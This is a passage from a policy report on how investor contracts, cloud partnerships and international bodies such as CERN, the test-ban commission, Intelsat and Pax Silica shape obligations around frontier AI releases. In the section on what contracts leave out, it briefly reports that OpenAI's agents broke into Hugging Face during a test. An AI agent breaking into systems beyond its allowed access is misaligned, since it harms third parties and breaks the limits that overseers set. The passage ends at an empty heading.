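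In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. It used Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), takes no position on whether anyone acted illegally. Commissioner Ferguson dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

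To protect trade secrets, the staff often attributed a term to "at least one" partnership without identifying it. They also redacted some of the most relevant details, including the matters on which one cloud company had a right to give its partner input. At least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. The agency had asked about decisions on new product releases, but the published version does not show whether any cloud company could speed up or stop a release.

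According to press reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The investors received equity and a share of some revenue, and the developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic reportedly promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google, which was more than Google had invested.

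This "circular spending", as FTC staff call it, reduces the investor's risk. One cloud company noted in internal documents that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. A cautious developer would therefore cost such an investor less than the size of the investment suggests.

Some contracts also restricted where a developer could sell its models. At least one developer could not offer a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. This term seems to rule out a cautious release in which the developer first offers the model only on its own service and watches how people use it. The developer can still withhold the model from everyone.

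In return, some investors had access to their partner's models and development methods, and at least one partnership let engineers from one company work inside the other. A cloud company could therefore learn of a dangerous capability before any regulator did. The staff describe how information from these partnerships could help the cloud companies build competing products, but they do not describe any duty to pass on a safety warning.

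### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019. Its 27% stake in the company's for-profit arm was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, according to Microsoft (2025). Without OpenAI's funding rounds shortly before then, the stake would have been 32.5%. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports that OpenAI has since raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Microsoft's share has therefore probably fallen again.

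Microsoft has no seat on OpenAI's board. Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until 2023. Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's board, but withdrew them in July 2024 while antitrust authorities were examining the partnership. A spokesperson promised regular meetings instead, partly to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". Microsoft can raise concerns or complain about delays at these meetings, but nothing public suggests that it can veto OpenAI's decisions.

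The clearest power to stop a release came from OpenAI's agreement with Delaware's attorney general, not from the investor's contract. Under that agreement, made when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a safety committee of the non-profit that controls the company could halt the release of a model. Microsoft's summary of its own new agreement with OpenAI, published the same day, doesn't mention this power or commit Microsoft to respecting it.

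Under the October terms, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It also kept rights until 2030 at the latest to confidential research, which Microsoft says includes "models intended for internal deployment or research only." If OpenAI withheld a model from release because it was dangerous, Microsoft might still have some right to it. Neither company has published the contract language that determines whether Microsoft could offer that model to customers.

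Microsoft and OpenAI already had one dispute-prone arrangement of this kind, a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major deployments. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, had accepted this procedure, but in 2022 it tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had reviewed it. A Microsoft spokesman confirmed this to The New York Times in 2024. The board later approved the test.

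### The clause on artificial general intelligence

For years, the partnership's most unusual term tied Microsoft's exclusive rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had publicly defined as a system that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. According to Fortune (2025), those rights would end when OpenAI reached AGI, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened.

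The clause gave OpenAI a way to keep its most powerful system from its largest investor. It also gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement. Because the clause depended on economic usefulness, it was a poor measure of danger, since a model could help someone make a biological weapon long before it could do most office jobs.

The October 2025 agreement changed the clause to require an independent panel of experts to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and Microsoft's rights to confidential research, but Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products, including those developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

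Those four words are the closest thing to a safety obligation in Microsoft's public account. The account does not specify what counts as appropriate, who would decide, whether OpenAI could withhold a model if the guardrails were missing, or who would choose the expert panel.

Six months later, the two companies removed the AGI clause, as The Decoder reported. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence, which would no longer be exclusive. The April announcement does not mention the expert panel or the guardrails, so it is unclear whether any part of them survives.

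This is an improvement in one respect, because neither company now loses revenue-sharing money if the other wins a dispute over the definition of AGI. But the panel was the only outside party in the published terms, and the public had no say when the companies stopped mentioning it.

The October agreement contained two other limits that show how specific a contract can be. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. OpenAI could publish a model's weights only if the model met certain capability criteria. The companies disclosed neither the thresholds nor the criteria. These limits may well have been meant to protect each company's business, but similar terms could be used for safety, to limit how large a model a developer trains or which weights it publishes.

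### How much pressure Microsoft's computers can exert

OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft at first. It agreed in 2019 to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still under way 17 months later. A developer that needs more than a year to change suppliers has a strong reason to heed its current one.

OpenAI now has more choice of cloud providers. In its October 2025 deal with Microsoft, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. Since April 2026, OpenAI has been able to sell all its products through any cloud company, though they must normally appear first on Azure. Amazon has said it plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which plans to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft hinted that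 it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

OpenAI warned prospective investors this year that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* reports that OpenAI considers the warning a standard disclosure. Microsoft also earns more when OpenAI sells more, up to a cap. Microsoft therefore has a reason to want early releases and some means of pressing for them, but no published right to demand them.

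More detail may come out if OpenAI sells shares to the public. It filed a draft registration statement in May 2026, but the draft is confidential and the company has ruled out a listing before 2027.

### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Anthropic has listed its shares, so outsiders now know much more about its contracts. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) could still only estimate Amazon's stake because Amazon did not disclose the percentage. In October, Anthropic published a prospectus and 33 exhibits, including several of its financing agreements.

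Amazon and Google own Class N shares in Anthropic, which have no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as mainly "strategic business partners". Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a buyer could gain voting rights that Amazon does not have. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon also has no seat or observer on the board.

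After the November listing, Amazon held 14.7% of Anthropic and Google held 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Amazon's figure seems to conflict with the 12% limit on its stake that Mint found in the prospectus, but the two percentages probably count different shares. Amazon's holding was worth about $159 billion at the offer price, which is less than 11% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation including shares it may still have to issue.

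The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so the remaining shareholders could not outvote it even if they all agreed (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

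On paper, neither investor can vote down a decision to delay a model. That protects the decision only while the people in charge want to make it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and considers the trust a good governance body rather than a safety body.

### What a delay would cost Anthropic

Investors without votes can still influence a company through its bills. If Anthropic finished a model, found that it could help someone make a biological weapon, and held it back for six months, the effects of the delay would differ between its main contracts.

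Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. If it spends less, it pays the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Amazon has separately agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, which it releases as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, accepts up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, but any that Anthropic issues during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%.

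| Contract | What it depends on | Likely effect of a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases from Amazon's cloud | A fixed minimum by April 2036 | Anthropic owes the same amount |
| Amazon's financing | Computing capacity | Little direct effect |
| Google's funding | Revenue, if Google applies the targets | Google might be able to withhold money |
| Broadcom's chip lease | Quarterly rent | Rent and interest continue |

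Google's targets are the ones to worry about, because a developer that could lose billions by missing a sales figure has a strong reason to release a model on time, even if nobody at Google asks it to. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are low enough to allow a long delay.

Together, these commitments may put more pressure on Anthropic than any single investor does. By The Tech Portal's count, the company has promised about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, so a year at that pace would bring in slightly less than it owes for computing alone. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it raised roughly another $100 billion in November. It could therefore afford to hold back one model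 for six months, but a pause of several years would be much harder to sustain.

Amazon or Google, acting alone, would find it difficult to put more pressure on Anthropic by restricting its computing power, because Anthropic has other suppliers. An announcement published by GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, describes agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, five from Google and Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's computers. If Amazon broke its contract, Anthropic could also escape the $110 billion minimum.

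But moving a model is slow, because software for Amazon's chips does not run on Google's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models, and 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through them. A cloud company's threat to promote a rival's model might therefore be more effective than a threat to switch off the computers.

No published account of these contracts mentions a duty for Amazon or Google to test Anthropic's models or to support a decision to delay releasing one. Their duties as members of the Frontier Model Forum are separate from their investments.

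### Stargate's funders and technology partners

Amazon and Google are both investors and suppliers. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that Stargate, a company set up to build data centres for OpenAI, intended to invest $500 billion over four years. OpenAI listed Stargate's investors and suppliers separately. The initial equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. The initial technology partners were Arm, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI.

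An equity funder owns part of the venture and makes money if the data centres do. A technology partner sells it chips, designs or services and can profit even if the venture loses money. MGX was only a funder, Nvidia was at that stage only a technology partner, and Oracle and OpenAI were both.

The funders have more reason to want OpenAI to release models quickly, because unused data centres earn no revenue. The technology partners may have more immediate power, since a chipmaker can delay a delivery, while a shareholder cannot easily recover money already spent on a building. Any assessment of who could press OpenAI for a release therefore has to consider both lists.

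The announcement gave SoftBank financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, which suggests that OpenAI, rather than its funders, would decide what to run on the computers. It did not disclose voting rights, the conditions for further funding, or what would happen if OpenAI needed less capacity because it had paused a model. It also assigned no safety obligation to any company it listed. As far as the public can tell, SoftBank and MGX could finance the world's largest models without accepting any duty about how OpenAI tests them.

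### What contracts do better than consortia

These partnership agreements are far more specific than the membership rules of most AI consortia. Amazon's contract with Anthropic specifies a sum, a date and what Anthropic owes if it falls short. If the two companies disagree, either can ask a court to decide without having to persuade a board of its competitors to act.

Investors could use the same tools for safety. Amazon already releases money in instalments when Anthropic reaches a milestone. Amazon could make an instalment depend on an outside evaluator's report that Anthropic had tested its latest model and fixed the serious problems. Broadcom's higher interest rate could apply after a developer's agents broke into another company's systems. Google could suspend its revenue targets while a model was under review. This would probably be the most useful change because it would remove a reason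 to rush.

Giving investors this power is risky because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build their own models, and one of them could use a safety condition to hold back a competitor. An independent evaluator should therefore decide whether the developer has met the condition, using criteria agreed in advance.

### What contracts leave out

A contract mainly protects the companies that sign it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's promises to Microsoft and probably could not have enforced them. The parties can also change their minds, as Microsoft and OpenAI did about AGI.

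As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty. Amazon could bring such a case, but someone harmed by a model could not unless they owned enough stock.

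Critics of Anthropic's listing had no formal way to object. Some published an open letter accusing the company of recklessness, and others protested outside its headquarters and near the Nasdaq, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. A consortium could give critics a seat or at least a right to comment, though few existing ones do.

Disclosure rules are written for investors, so they do not fill this gap. American securities law lets a company black out a contract term that it treats as confidential and that is not material, meaning that a reasonable investor would not consider it important. Google's revenue targets may qualify for redaction under that test, but people who might be harmed by a rushed release have a different reason to see them. The companies could keep their prices secret and still publish every term that ties money to sales, a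 release date or the result of a safety test.

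## States that paid for bodies whose duties they had not accepted

Governments were funding international bodies without accepting their duties long before anyone proposed such a body for AI. The United States put $531 million into CERN's Large Hadron Collider without joining CERN. It is also billed more than any other state for monitoring a nuclear test ban it has never ratified. By contrast, a country that invested in Intelsat, an international satellite consortium, got votes and duties along with its share.

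### The American contribution to the LHC

In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a machine in Texas that would have been more powerful than CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). American particle physicists then needed access to the LHC, and CERN needed help paying for it. In December 1997 the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation signed an agreement with CERN that divided the American contribution into three parts.

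| Purpose | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator components | $110 million | Magnets and other parts built by US national laboratories |
| Accelerator supplies | $90 million | CERN's purchases from American companies |
| The ATLAS and CMS detectors | $331 million | Mostly parts and work from American universities and laboratories |

The $90 million was closest to cash, but it had to go to American suppliers. Most of the contribution therefore went to American firms and laboratories and reached CERN as equipment.

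A state that contributes in kind still owes parts that work. The United States had accepted none of the duties of a CERN member, but it had promised working magnets for the LHC. In March 2007, the supports inside a magnet from Fermilab, a US national laboratory near Chicago, broke during a pressure test in the LHC tunnel. Fermilab had made a design error, and its engineers helped CERN repair that magnet and the others like it.

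In return for its contribution, the United States became an observer, so its representatives could read the CERN Council's papers and join discussions of the LHC but not vote. Under CERN's founding convention of 1953, only member states adopt the budget, approve the scientific programme and appoint the director-general. Each has one vote, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the dues, has no more votes than Estonia. A member that falls too far behind on its payments can lose its vote. The existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one.

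CERN also has associate members, which pay at least a tenth of what full membership would cost them and do not vote in the Council either. Their payments are ongoing, whereas the American contribution to building the LHC was a fixed sum. The difference mattered in 2001, when CERN found that the collider would cost hundreds of millions of Swiss francs more than planned. CERN cut other work and borrowed to cover the gap, and its members repaid the loan through their dues, while the United States owed nothing extra.

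Full membership in CERN would give the United States only one vote, and it would be expensive because dues depend on national income. The American economy is about as large as those of all CERN's members combined. Unless the Council agreed to a cap, the United States could owe more in a single year than it spent on building the LHC.

More than 1,700 American scientists had worked on the LHC and its detectors by the time it started up in 2008, although the United States had no vote in CERN's Council. CERN gives researchers access to its experiments whether or not their governments have a vote, and researchers must follow its safety rules while there. The agreement therefore gave the United States most of what it wanted, and CERN's members kept control of the machine.

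### Whether an observer has to check for danger

In 2008 two private citizens, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop American participation in the LHC. They feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and argued that the US government should have studied the environmental risk before helping to build it. CERN's own safety review had found no danger, because cosmic rays have produced more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm.

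The court dismissed the case, *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, without deciding who was right about the physics. American law requires an environmental study only for a "major federal action". The judge reasoned that the project was not one, because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control it. In 2010 an appeals court also ruled against Sancho, reasoning that the United States was only an observer at CERN, so the government's failure to write a study could not have caused the harm he feared.

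The ruling did no harm at CERN, where the members had commissioned a competent safety review themselves. The same reasoning would be more troubling for a project with a real chance of disaster. A government could pay for 9% of it, decline a vote, and then argue that it had no duty to examine the risk because it had no vote.

### The test ban commission

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. The United States signed it the day it opened for signature in 1996, but the Senate rejected ratification in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty will enter into force only after the 44 states it names have ratified it. Nine have not, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia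 revoked its ratification in 2023.

The signatories began building the treaty's monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to take effect. They set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO after the permanent organisation it is meant to become. Every signatory has a seat and must pay a share of the costs. As a signatory, the United States is a full member, though it is not a party to the treaty. It is less free than a pure sponsor such as the Packard Foundation because it has accepted a duty to pay.

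The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the commission's 2026 budget as $139.3 million, the same as the year before. The commission divides this according to the UN scale, under which no country pays more than 22%, and adjusts the shares because some UN members have not signed the treaty. The American share should therefore be slightly over 22%, or about $31 million. A critical commentary from the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, puts US funding at $29 million a year.

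The United States has one vote, like every other signatory, but can lose it by not paying its dues. It lost its vote in May 2007, when it owed $38 million, according to The Washington Times (2007). The Bush administration opposed the treaty, and since 2002 it had withheld about $800,000 a year meant for on-site inspections, which it doubted would work. Larger shortfalls followed when the State Department asked Congress for less than the full dues. Until the United States paid its arrears, the commission could not hire Americans. But it kept sending Washington the monitoring data, the benefit that American intelligence officials valued most.

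### What the American money built

The monitoring system is designed to detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the atmosphere, and it samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of the stations.

Assessed dues go into a common budget, so it is hard to say which stations the United States paid for, but its voluntary contributions are easier to trace. In 2011 it pledged up to $25.5 million to rebuild a station in the French Southern Territories that monitors the ocean for explosions. According to CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States*, this was the last of the network's 11 hydroacoustic stations, and the pledge came weeks after an in-kind pledge worth $8.9 million. All 11 are now certified.

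After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, one of the system's stations in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive material that confirmed the explosion was nuclear. North Korea had not signed the treaty, but its neighbours and the United States could still learn what it had done.

The network also reaches places where the United States could not install its own instruments. The only station the commission certified in 2025 was in China. China would probably not accept an American monitoring post there, but it hosts stations for an international body in which it has the same vote as the United States. American dues therefore buy information that the United States would struggle to get alone, which helps explain why several administrations that opposed ratification kept paying.

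### What the missing ratification prevents

The commission can detect a suspicious event, but it cannot send inspectors to the site, because states can demand short-notice inspections only after the treaty enters into force. If sensors recorded a small tremor near a former test site, governments could argue for months about whether it was an earthquake, a mining blast or a weak nuclear test, and inspectors would have no right to examine the ground for evidence that might settle the argument.

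American ratification alone would not change this, because eight other states would still have to ratify, though it could make some of them more willing. Robert Floyd, who heads the commission, told reporters in April 2026 that the United States, Russia and China needed to find a way to ratify together. Until they do, each can justify not ratifying by citing the other two.

As a signatory, the United States does have one duty under the treaty: it must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) argues that this duty still forbids an American nuclear test. That argument is stronger than the possible reply that the government ended the duty in February 2018 by announcing it would not seek the Senate's approval. The government also kept its signature and its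 seat, and it continued to support the monitoring system. By contrast, when it wanted to escape its signature on the treaty creating the International Criminal Court in 2002, it sent the United Nations a letter saying so. No court is likely to decide the question, and Washington could send a similar letter about the test ban at any time.

That weakness became more serious on October 30, 2025, when President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary suggested that Trump meant experiments without a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the treaty permits. The day after Trump's announcement, the United States for the first time cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting the treaty and the worldwide halt to testing.

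### Late payments in 2025 and 2026

The United States has also fallen behind on its dues again. It was one of 20 states that had paid only part of their 2025 dues by December 31, 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) for that date. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) for August 23, 2026, lists 95 states that had paid their 2026 dues in full and 27, including China and Russia, that had paid part. The United States is on neither list.

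At the end of 2025, the signatories still owed about 16% of the year's dues, up from about 5% a year earlier. The United States probably accounts for most of the increase, since none of the other 19 states that paid only part of their dues has a bill nearly as large. A state loses its vote if it doesn't pay within a year of receiving its bill, so the United States risked losing its vote in 2026 unless it paid the rest of its 2025 dues. The August list covers only 2026 dues, so it does not show whether the United States did so.

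Some of the monitoring equipment is wearing out, and the commission has had to look for money to replace it. States gave up $12.4 million they could have reclaimed from an earlier surplus, most of it to keep the stations working. In August 2026 the European Union expressed concern about the frozen budget and urged countries in arrears to pay without further delay (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026).

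The commission's annual report also lists the United States among the countries that made voluntary contributions in 2025, the year it failed to pay its full dues. Donors can choose what their voluntary gifts pay for, while the members agree on how dues are spent. If an organisation accepts gifts in place of dues, its richest member may therefore end up setting its priorities without winning a vote.

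On balance, American money has made the test ban easier to verify, so a state planning a secret explosion has more reason to expect detection. The money has not made the ban more binding on the United States. The commission also depends for more than a fifth of its budget on a government that has threatened to resume testing.

### Intelsat and votes in proportion to investment

Intelsat's founders tied votes to money. In August 1964, a group of mostly Western countries signed an interim agreement to build a worldwide system of communications satellites. Each named an investor, usually its telephone authority. The American investor was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier. It took a 61% share and managed the system.

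A committee of the larger investors made the decisions, with votes in proportion to their shares. Ordinary matters needed only a simple majority, so Comsat could settle those alone. For the most important decisions, such as choosing the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest investor's by at least 12.5 percentage points, which meant 73.5% with Comsat at 61%. Comsat could block any decision, but to pass one of the most important ones it needed more support than Britain, the second-largest investor, could provide with its 8.4%.

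Countries that joined later could take up to 17% of the shares between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. Comsat's share could therefore fall no lower than 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%, so it would keep its majority however many countries joined under the interim agreement.

Other governments accepted this at first because the United States had the rockets and most of the expertise. They liked it less as they gained experience, and they negotiated a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. It limited any one investor to 40% of the votes on the board and divided any excess equally among the others. A major decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the support of all but three members, regardless of how many votes they held.

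The permanent agreement also tied each investor's share to how much it used the satellites, so a country that sent more telephone calls through the system had to provide more capital and got more votes. Members had to consult Intelsat before setting up a competing international satellite system, to make sure it would not do the consortium significant economic harm. The United States was bound by that duty even when it was the largest investor, and no government could pay a large share while remaining outside the rules.

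### How to count voting power

An investor's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose four states set up a consortium in which they hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs more than 50 to pass. A state is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Eight coalitions have enough votes to win.

| Coalition | Total votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
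| 40 + 25 | 65 | 40 and 25 |
| 40 + 20 | 60 | 40 and 20 |
| 40 + 15 | 55 | 40 and 15 |
| 25 + 20 + 15 | 60 | 25, 20 and 15 |
| 40 + 25 + 20 | 85 | 40 |
| 40 + 25 + 15 | 80 | 40 |
| 40 + 20 + 15 | 75 | 40 |
| All four | 100 | None |

The largest state is decisive six times and each of the others twice. The state with 25 votes therefore has no more power than the state with 15, although it may have paid two-thirds more. Each of these two can win only by joining the largest state or both of the other small ones.

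The American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised this method in the 1960s. A state's Banzhaf index is the number of times it is decisive divided by the total for all states. Here the total is 12, so the largest state has 6/12, or half the power, and each of the others has 2/12, or a sixth.

The result would change if the same four states needed two-thirds of the votes. The largest would be decisive four times and each of the others twice. The other three have only 60 votes between them, so the largest would gain a veto. But its share of the power would fall from 50% to 40%, because it could no longer win with a single partner.

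Intelsat's first voting rule could leave an investor with no power. If Comsat has its 61 votes, three partners have 16, 13 and 10, and a major decision needs 73.5, Comsat can win with either of the larger partners but reaches only 71 with the smallest. The smallest partner's votes are also unnecessary once a larger partner has joined Comsat, so it never affects the outcome, although it provides a tenth of the capital. Comsat is decisive in six winning coalitions, each of the larger partners in two, and the smallest in none.

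The index treats every coalition as equally likely, though allies tend to vote together. It also omits the influence that comes from being able to leave. In the first example, the state with 25 votes could threaten to withdraw a quarter of the budget, which might worry the others more than its vote does. An outside sponsor with no votes would have an index of zero even if the consortium could not survive without its money. Anyone planning a multinational AI laboratory on Intelsat's model would need to examine both the voting rule and the budget.

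### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that want to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and other inputs AI depends on. It has no dues like CERN's or weighted votes like Intelsat's. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, asks governments to share a vision and cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies", so each country keeps its own laws.

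From the beginning, some governments have taken part in Pax Silica without signing its declaration. The United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended the launch in December 2025 but did not sign, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The Emirates joined a few weeks later, and the EU signed in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement but is not a formal signatory, according to Startmag. By the summer, the group had 24 countries, plus the EU and Taiwan, by Bean's count in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

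Fewer than half of those countries signed the next document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed it on November 15, 2026. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, but it is unclear whether they did. Other participants not among the ten signatories include Finland, Greece, Norway, the Philippines and Panama.

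Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the whole declaration, which defines two things the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are the goods, software and knowledge behind AI whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" covers the ports, energy systems, networks and digital platforms that the supply chains rely on. The signatories agree that protecting both is "a shared endeavor".

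The declaration is a fairly general pledge. A country that signed does not have to pay anything, change its export controls or let anyone inspect its ports. The declaration contains no votes, penalties or procedure for leaving. It also does not mention testing AI models, so an AI developer in a signatory country has the same safety obligations as before.

The most specific promise is to set up working groups. Three days after the signing, all five were still only "proposed", according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), though governments had discussed what the groups might produce within six months. One would deal with the security and resilience of AI. The declaration describes the groups as "among us", meaning the signatories. A government that signed will have gained little over one that did not, unless the groups are closed to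 non-signatories, in which case signing will at least have given it a say in the agenda.

The money is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that Congress had appropriated or the department had spent any of it. Bean reports proposals for investment from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati fund Mubadala. SoftBank is a private company, so Japan's signature would not bind it to the declaration, however much it invested.

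A separate American project offers up to $50 million for a system that would use AI to check cargo and speed approved shipments through customs. It would start in Panama, which takes part in Pax Silica but was not among the ten signatories. Bean adds that a second phase could include Indonesia, which had not joined Pax Silica. The grant winner will have to meet conditions that could well be stricter than anything the ten governments accepted in San Francisco.

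CEPA, an American think tank, calls Pax Silica's commitments vague and its criteria for participants unclear. Bean acknowledges the complaint that the group is non-binding, but considers it the best-placed of its kind and sees its flexibility as an advantage. The United States can make a separate agreement with each partner, covering minerals with one and chip factories with another. Those agreements may contain duties, but a country would owe them to the United States rather than to the other participants. Bean found few tangible results from the group by the summer of 2026.

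The declaration may still be useful if governments later write its definitions into their export laws, much as California drew on the Seoul pledge. Common definitions would make it harder to smuggle restricted chips through the country with the loosest rules. That benefit would depend on whether participants such as the Netherlands, which makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, used the same definitions even if they had not signed.

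The more specific talks on AI safety were between the United States and China. In September, the American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier discussed an emergency system for their governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents. It was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A firm agreement to give such warnings would be a clearer safety obligation than anything in the San Francisco Declaration, and the United States would owe it to China, which is outside Pax Silica.

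## Proposals for a multinational frontier AI laboratory

A multinational frontier AI laboratory would pool several countries' money, chips and researchers to train models that few of them could afford alone. Such laboratories are mostly still proposals, although Europe now has its own project, the European Future AI Initiative. Most of the plans borrow from CERN, where members have equal votes, or from Intelsat, where votes depended on investment. The plans differ in how much a country would have to agree to before it could use the models.

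### A European laboratory under EU law

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design for a laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that published the plan, expects the laboratory to cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. By comparison, the EU caps computing investment in each of its existing "AI Factories" at €400 million, which at the time would have bought about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

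The EU, national governments and companies would provide most of this money. A data-centre operator might offer a low long-term price, for example, and a drug company might pay in advance to use secure computers. Companies could also fund specific research programmes in return for part of the intellectual property. They would advise the laboratory but have no vote.

The plan's legal basis is Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to create a "Joint Undertaking", a legal body for research that can combine public and private partners. The Good Lobby, a non-profit, compared this form with those of CERN and four other institutions and found it suited the plan best. A Joint Undertaking can take private money, pay competitive salaries, admit countries outside the EU and share profits among its members. It is also quick to set up. EuroHPC, the Joint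 Undertaking for supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed, while a new treaty would probably take years.

But EuroHPC then struggled to hire. EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff after missing its recruitment target for 2023. Petropoulos and colleagues blame restrictions EuroHPC placed on its own hiring and an unclear division of powers, both of which a new body could avoid.

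Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI laboratories, argue that a real CERN for AI would need a treaty, purely public funding and independence from both industry and the European Commission. The Joint Undertaking would have none of these. It would keep companies off the board, which partly answers the objection about industry, but a laboratory that relies on a drug company's money has some reason to choose programmes that drug companies like. The Commission might also hold a tie-breaking seat. And the first €35 billion would last only three years, whereas CERN's treaty has kept it funded for decades. The Joint Undertaking is still the better way to start, because a frontier laboratory's plans may be out of date after several years of treaty negotiations.

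### What each tier could decide and see

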